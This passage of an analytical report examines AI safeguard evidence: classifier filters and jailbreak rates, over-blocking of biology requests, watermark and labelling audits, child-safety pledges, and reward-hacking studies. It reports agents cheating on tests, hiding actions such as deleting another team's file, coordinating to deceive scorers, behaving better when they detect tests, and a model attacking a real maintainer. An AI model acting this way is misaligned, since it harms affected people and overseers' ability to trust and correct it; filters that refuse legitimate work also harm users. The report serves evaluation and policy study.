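Filters offer weaker guarantees, but they can handle content that is hard to describe in a formal rule. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a well-tested example, are meant to stop users from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. CaMeL, by contrast, is designed to guard against outside text and treats the user as trusted.

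Anthropic starts with a "constitution" for the filter, a list in ordinary language of what it should allow, such as help with college chemistry, and what it should block, such as help making a chemical weapon. A language model generates training examples from the list, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on them. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version reduced the success rate of attempts to get around Claude's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's researchers reported that the classifiers required 23.7% more computing power and increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points across 5,000 real conversations.

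The version from January 2026 is much cheaper because it does most of its work with a probe, a simple calculation on signals that Claude already produces while writing. The probe screens every conversation and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, which reads both the request and the answer. For those cases, the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

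In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared this system with three others. They counted it as a serious failure when a tester found a way to get detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Requests refused | Serious failures per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 100 | 0.073% | 1.9 |
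| One classifier that reads requests and answers together | 150 | 0.038% | 0.9 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.9 |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.5 |

The new system saves a lot of computing power. Anthropic estimates that it would add only about 1% to the computing power needed to run Claude Opus 4. In this comparison, the refusal rate fell by about a third, from 0.073% with the older system to 0.05% with the new one, and the two intermediate systems refused even less. Anthropic advertises an 87% drop, but that figure uses a starting rate of 0.38%.

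The evidence that the new system is also the most secure is weaker. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on roughly 198,000 attempts and found one serious failure. If the new system were only as secure as the two-classifier system, they would still have had about a 48% chance of finding at most one failure. If it were only as secure as the older system, that chance would still have been about 12%. The new system is clearly hard to defeat, but one failure is not enough data to rank it precisely.

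Filters can also look for misuse after the model has answered. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from Anthropic in which Claude assesses each conversation after responding. On Claude Fable 5, it caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and wrongly flagged 1% of the others. At those rates, if 100 out of a million conversations were harmful, the method would catch 78 of them and also flag about 10,000 harmless ones. That would make it a very poor way to decide whom to block, but it can help reviewers decide where to look. Zhang and colleagues report that it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed.

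### The cost to honest users

An average refusal rate can hide a severe effect on a particular group. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards blocked almost all questions about biology and sent them to a less capable model. Biologists could hardly use Fable 5 for work, though a novelist might never have noticed the restriction. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocked a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests because missing a dangerous one could be catastrophic. The alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months.

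In August Anthropic retrained the filter and cut the number of diverted biology requests by about 85%, though the filter still diverted work on virology, toxicology and molecular design. In June it had made its cybersecurity filter stricter after Amazon researchers reported a way around it. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the new version blocked that technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless programming requests. Anthropic could make both changes without retraining Fable 5 itself, which is an advantage over filtering the training data.

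A separate filter also lets a company offer the same model to different users on different terms. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply to use Mythos.

Comparing such pairs gives a rough estimate of how much the safeguards reduce performance. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the technology blogger paddo (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 percentage points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks, because safeguards interrupted work unrelated to cybersecurity. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes another test, in which the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks Fable 5 answered itself and 17.6% for tasks its safeguards diverted to an older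 model. That gap is harder to interpret because the diverted tasks may have been more difficult.

### Protection that people switch off

Overly narrow rules can also make a system less safe. Mondl and colleagues observed in field testing that such rules make agents so much less useful that developers disable the protection entirely. They don't report how often this happens, but even a moderate rate would matter. Suppose strict rules stop 99% of forbidden actions but only 50% of developers keep them on, while looser rules stop 80% and 90% of developers keep them on. If all the developers face similar risks, the strict rules stop about 50% of forbidden actions overall and the looser rules stop 72%.

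A developer can also leave its own safeguards off. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that Anthropic's biology classifiers did not run on those 133 million chats, which took place over 11 months. The classifiers therefore could not have blocked any dangerous answers in them, however accurate they were. Anthropic disclosed the gap in a risk report in August 2026.

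## Whether promises reach products and organisations

A safeguard that works in the laboratory protects people only if the company includes it in the product. Outsiders can check some promises by using the product. One of the easiest to check is the 2023 pledge to the White House to develop watermarks or similar marks for AI-generated images and sound.

### Marks in AI-generated images

An image generator can mark its output by writing a note in the file's metadata, the descriptive text stored with the picture. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes the main standard for signing these notes, which makes them hard to forge. Anyone can still delete the note, and social media platforms often delete it automatically. A generator can also add an invisible watermark by slightly altering the pixels. The watermark is harder to remove, but only the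 right software can detect it.

Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, tested 50 popular image generators. They made at least two images with each, usually including a fake photograph of Donald Trump in a McDonald's, and searched the files for marks. Only 19 of the generators (38%) added a machine-readable mark, and five of those marked only some images. Nine offered a visible mark, but users could remove it in five of them, for example by paying for a subscription.

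Most of the companies behind these 50 generators never signed the White House commitments, so the 38% figure does not measure how many signatories kept their word. A fairer comparison is among the ten generators from companies that had developed their own image models. Four of those companies (OpenAI, Google, Adobe and Stability AI) had signed, and all four marked their images. Four of the six that had not signed (xAI, Midjourney, Ideogram and Runway) also marked theirs, while Craiyon and Leonardo.Ai did not.

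The signatories therefore seem to have kept this promise, but the comparison is very weak evidence that signing made a difference. If the two generators without marks had been picked at random from the ten, both would have come from non-signatories one time in three.

The researchers also found an invisible watermark in images from DreamStudio, Stability AI's own website, but none in images from the company's open-weight SDXL model when they ran it through Hugging Face. This suggests that the software around the model added the watermark, so anyone who downloads the model can leave it out.

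### Labels on social media

A machine-readable mark helps people only if a platform reads it and shows them a label. Meta, Google and LinkedIn spoke publicly in 2024 about helping users recognise AI-generated content. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, tested five platforms in 2025 by publishing 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own AI tools.

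Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. In September, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues uploaded 17 files from ten AI tools and checked for labels a day later (*Drowning in AI Slop*, 2026).

| Platform | Labelled in March 2026 | Labelled in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | 82% (14 of 17) |
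| YouTube | About 50% | 63% (5 of 8) |
| TikTok | About 33% | 59% (10 of 17) |
| X | Not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |

The platforms probably improved, but the improvement can't be measured as precisely as the table suggests. The September audit used more tools, far fewer files and a single account on each platform. Some of Instagram's failures in March also began with the generator, because Meta's own AI tool did not seem to attach C2PA data, even though Meta sits on the coalition's steering committee. In both audits, results depended heavily on which tool was paired with which platform. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's models in March, according to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. In September TikTok labelled neither of the OpenAI files, although both carried the C2PA data that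 TikTok claims to read.

The improvement is also hard to credit to voluntary promises, because new rules on marking AI content took effect in California and the European Union on 2 August 2026, between the two audits. The law has not produced full compliance either. That month, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS examined 13 providers of AI tools with enough users to fall under the Californian law, which requires them to offer the public a way to detect content made with their tools. Seven appeared to have no such detector. Of the dedicated detectors available, only one recognised every image from its own company's generator.

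Uploading a fresh file is an easy test, since its marks are usually intact. Rijsbosch and Bekavac's team also collected 10,722 public posts and examined 500 of them by hand. They had found 400 of the 500 by searching for keywords on subjects such as war and elections, and among those they identified 43 deepfakes, meaning realistic fakes that could mislead a viewer. Only 14 of the 43 (33%) had a platform label. With so few cases, the true share for posts like these could be between about 20% and 47%. The deepfakes in the sample had a median of 160,000 views. The researchers counted a post as fake only if they saw clear signs, so they probably missed the most convincing ones.

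These figures look very different from the 92% that the White House scorecard gave signatories for watermarks, which was based on companies' own publications and some automatic passes. A company can deserve its score even if most people who see its images never learn that they are AI-generated. The White House commitment covered generators but not platforms, where much of the protection is lost. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that platforms commonly stripped the original marks from uploaded files, so a person who downloads a labelled video and posts it elsewhere may unintentionally remove the label.

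Incomplete labelling could do some harm. The same paper cites experiments in which labels helped people recognise AI-generated content but also made them more likely to believe misleading, unlabelled fakes. This side effect matters if two-thirds of the deepfakes on sensitive subjects have no label.

### The child-safety commitments

The "Safety by Design" commitments of April 2024 are a voluntary pledge to practise compliance-by-design. Thorn, a nonprofit that works against child sexual abuse, led them with All Tech Is Human, another nonprofit. Thorn (2025) lists 11 signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Invoke, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI.

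One of the commitments is to source training data responsibly and keep child sexual abuse material out of it, since a model that has learned from such images can reproduce them. This safeguard also covers downloaded copies of open-weight models, because it is applied to the training data. However, Meta (2024) committed to the principles "to be applied as appropriate", which leaves Meta to decide when they apply.

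Unlike the White House, Thorn asked for progress reports. It recommended one every three months, as Portnoff records in the third report, but only Civitai, Invoke and Metaphysic agreed. The other eight companies, including all the best-known developers, would report once a year. Thorn's first public report could therefore cover only Civitai, which hosts other people's models, and Metaphysic, which makes AI video for film studios.

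The reports depend on what companies choose to disclose. Thorn surveyed each company for the first one. According to Thorn's *Annual Progress Report* (2025), companies in the first annual round could rely on transparency reports they had already published, and some did. This saves work but makes companies harder to compare, and a document written for another purpose may not address each commitment. Thorn also has an interest in the success of its initiative, and its summary of the year, *Safety by Design* (2025), highlights "real wins".

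An independent audit would be unusually difficult here. A tester can ask an image generator for a fake photograph of a politician, but in many countries producing child abuse images is a crime, even to show that a safeguard has failed. An auditor could instead compare a company's training images with digital fingerprints of known abuse material, without anyone looking at the images. The company would have to open its data to the auditor, but as Thorn describes the commitments, companies agree only to share their own accounts of their progress.

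### How often AI agents cheat

Promises about how a model behaves are harder to check because behaviour varies from one run to the next. Gray Swan, a security company that tests AI models, launched a public tracker in December 2026 that covers 17 kinds of test. One measures reward hacking, in which an agent uses a shortcut to pass a check instead of doing the job properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a case in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting what it had done.

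Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives results for 20 models in 25 scenarios. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged across the scenarios. These are some of them:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
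| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

All four developers signed the September 2026 accord with the White House, so a buyer who knew only that a company had signed would know almost nothing about how its agents behave. Google's models scored from 8.0% to 62.8%, a wider gap than the one between GPT-6.2 Astra and Grok 4.7. A company-wide promise cannot explain such a large difference between two Google models.

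However, the results do not show that the accord failed. Gray Swan published them about two months after the signing, and the companies had until 31 December just to form monitoring teams and hire auditors. The accord also does not specifically mention cheating. Its closest clause concerns models that hack other systems in unintended ways, which is a much narrower problem than deleting a colleague's file. The scores would be more useful as a baseline for repeating the tests on the companies' new models a year later. Gray Swan could then see whether the models had improved, but it would need to compare them with models from similar developers outside the accord to judge whether the accord was the reason.

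Small differences in the table may be due to chance. Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, so it may not cheat less than Gemini 4 Neon. An average can also hide a pattern that matters to customers. An agent that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would be safe for most jobs but useless for one, yet it would score 4%, the same as an agent that cheated in 4% of runs in every scenario.

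Gray Swan keeps its test questions private, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model to pass them. It pays for the public tests itself, under a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. A low cheating score does not mean a model is safe in other ways. Models ranked differently on prompt injection, where Google's newest models were among the strongest.

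### How far the cheating rate depends on the test

Cheating rates depend heavily on the task and the instructions. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) asked OpenAI's Astra to play chess against a strong program and said the purpose was to measure "your ability". In all 20 attempts, Astra used a chess engine available on the computer and did not mention it in its final answer. After Hoang defined "your own ability" as relying on its own reasoning, Astra did not use the engine in any of five further attempts, and lost.

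The original instruction was arguably ambiguous, since a model trained to use tools might count them as part of its ability. That ambiguity is a weaker excuse for not mentioning the engine. Five attempts are too few to show that the clearer rule solved the problem. If Astra still used the engine 45% of the time, there would be about a 5% chance that it wouldn't use it in any of five attempts. But the drop from 20 out of 20 to none out of five is far too large to attribute to chance, and it suggests that developers can prevent some cheating by writing clearer rules.

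Other testers have found much more cheating than Gray Swan did, sometimes by the same companies' models. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), by MIRI, a research institute that warns of catastrophic risks from AI, cites the evaluation group METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at an early version of a test called MirrorCode, including by trying to steal the grading rubric. Opus 4.6 is older than the models in the table, so the gap may reflect progress as well as a different test.

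The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) studied cheating in its tests of hacking ability in July 2026. All five OpenAI and Anthropic models it examined cheated, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, and when asked afterwards, they called it wrong less than half the time. This can be consistent with the low scores on Gray Swan's tracker, because a model that cheats in only 0.8% of runs would have about an 80% chance of cheating at least once in 200 runs. AISI's figures may be too low, because it used another AI model to look for cheating and acknowledges that it may have missed some.

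Tests of single agents miss another danger, which arises when agents work in teams, as companies increasingly have them do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. When the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. Cheating also carried over to a new problem where agents had no teammates' work to copy. The rate there was 70% among agents previously shown an accepted cheat, compared with 32% among those whose earlier record had been blank.

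This is strong evidence about cause, because Vaid controlled what each agent saw. It also bears on how companies should keep a promise to monitor their agents, since a monitor that catches a cheat but leaves it where other agents can read it may not stop the cheating from spreading. Faisal reports that in the Hugging Face incident, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved message board while looking for ways to deceive the test's scoring program. A low cheating score for one agent working alone would have given little reassurance about how the agents would behave together.

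*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, has collected 3,607 public complaints about misbehaving agents, which add some evidence about ordinary work. An AI classifier rated 79% of them as causing minor harm or none, and 3.4% as severe. About 17% involved destructive actions and 6% involved reward hacking. Nobody has verified the complaints. They cannot provide a failure rate, because the number of tasks that went well is unknown, but they suggest that a tracker focused on reward hacking would miss much of what annoys or harms users.

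### Written codes and actual conduct

Some developers publish codes for how their models should behave, which gives outsiders a standard to test against. Microsoft released a draft of its Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft puts human control ahead of capability, autonomy and task completion. It requires a model to accept being shut down and to fail a task rather than get around a rule.

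That last requirement is clear enough to test, and a reward-hacking benchmark would be a reasonable way to do it. But Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and it intends a revised version to guide development from 2027, so the behaviour of its current models is not evidence of whether the code works. Researchers could make the before-and-after comparison that is missing for the White House commitments by testing Microsoft's and its competitors' models both now and after the code takes effect.

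Anthropic already trains its models on its constitution, but a test in July 2026 showed how far a model can still depart from such a document. The UK AI Security Institute was testing the hacking ability of Claude Mythos 5, which had internet access and its cybersecurity safeguards switched off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project, then created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. Muncaster (2026), in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, reports that OpenAI's models also attacked real people and organisations during the institute's tests. Stokel-Walker, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, treats the episode as part of a growing problem of control. The institute found that no harm resulted.

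*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) tested whether the model attacked because it thought everything in the test was imaginary. The institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, and the model attacked just as often. When the researchers asked it separately about such an attack, it often answered that attacking would be harmful. The model could apparently recognise that an attack was harmful and still carry it out, so a developer cannot check compliance with a code just by asking a model what the code requires.

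Anthropic's own review, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), calls the model's behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty". Publishing that judgement makes the company's account more credible, although it does not make the model safer.

The model was tested with its cybersecurity safeguards off, which customers do not usually get, and those safeguards might have blocked the attack. The incident is better evidence of what training alone had achieved than of how the product behaves in normal use. The effect of training still matters because a filter can fail or a company can leave it off. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the institute's replays, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models behaving well because they recognise a test, and the replays cannot easily separate this from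 an improvement that would also hold outside tests.

### Surveys of organisations

Most organisations that follow voluntary AI guidance only use AI systems that others developed. No auditor can inspect thousands of organisations, so researchers survey them. Australia's National AI Centre, a government body, commissioned one of the more careful surveys, the *Responsible AI Index*. For the 2024 edition, researchers surveyed 413 executives responsible for AI in sectors including finance, health, education and retail. They asked about 38 specific practices on matters such as oversight, safety, fairness and whether affected people can challenge a decision.

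Of the organisations surveyed, 78% believed they were using AI safely and responsibly, but according to the index this was correct in only 29% of cases. Organisations had adopted an average of 12 of the 38 practices. The gap is a good reason to distrust any survey that asks only whether a company "uses AI responsibly" or "follows" a particular framework. Such a survey would be very unreliable for NIST's framework, because NIST lets organisations use whichever parts suit them. A bank that had worked through all four functions and a shop that had written a one-page policy could both truthfully say they follow it.

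Asking about specific practices is better, but executives are still reporting on their own work. They may count a planned audit as a completed one, or may not know that staff ignore a procedure. Executives who are proud of their AI policies may also be more willing to take part. For both reasons, the average of 12 practices is more likely to be too high than too low.

The 2024 survey also cannot show whether Australia's guidance changed anything, because the government published its Voluntary AI Safety Standard at the same time as the results. Later editions can track whether practices became more common, but businesses may instead adopt them because of customers, insurers or foreign laws. Researchers could learn more by choosing a few dozen respondents at random and asking to see evidence, such as a system's risk assessment or the record of its last test. They could compare companies certified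 to ISO/IEC 42001 with similar uncertified ones in the same way, as economists eventually did for the standard's environmental counterpart.
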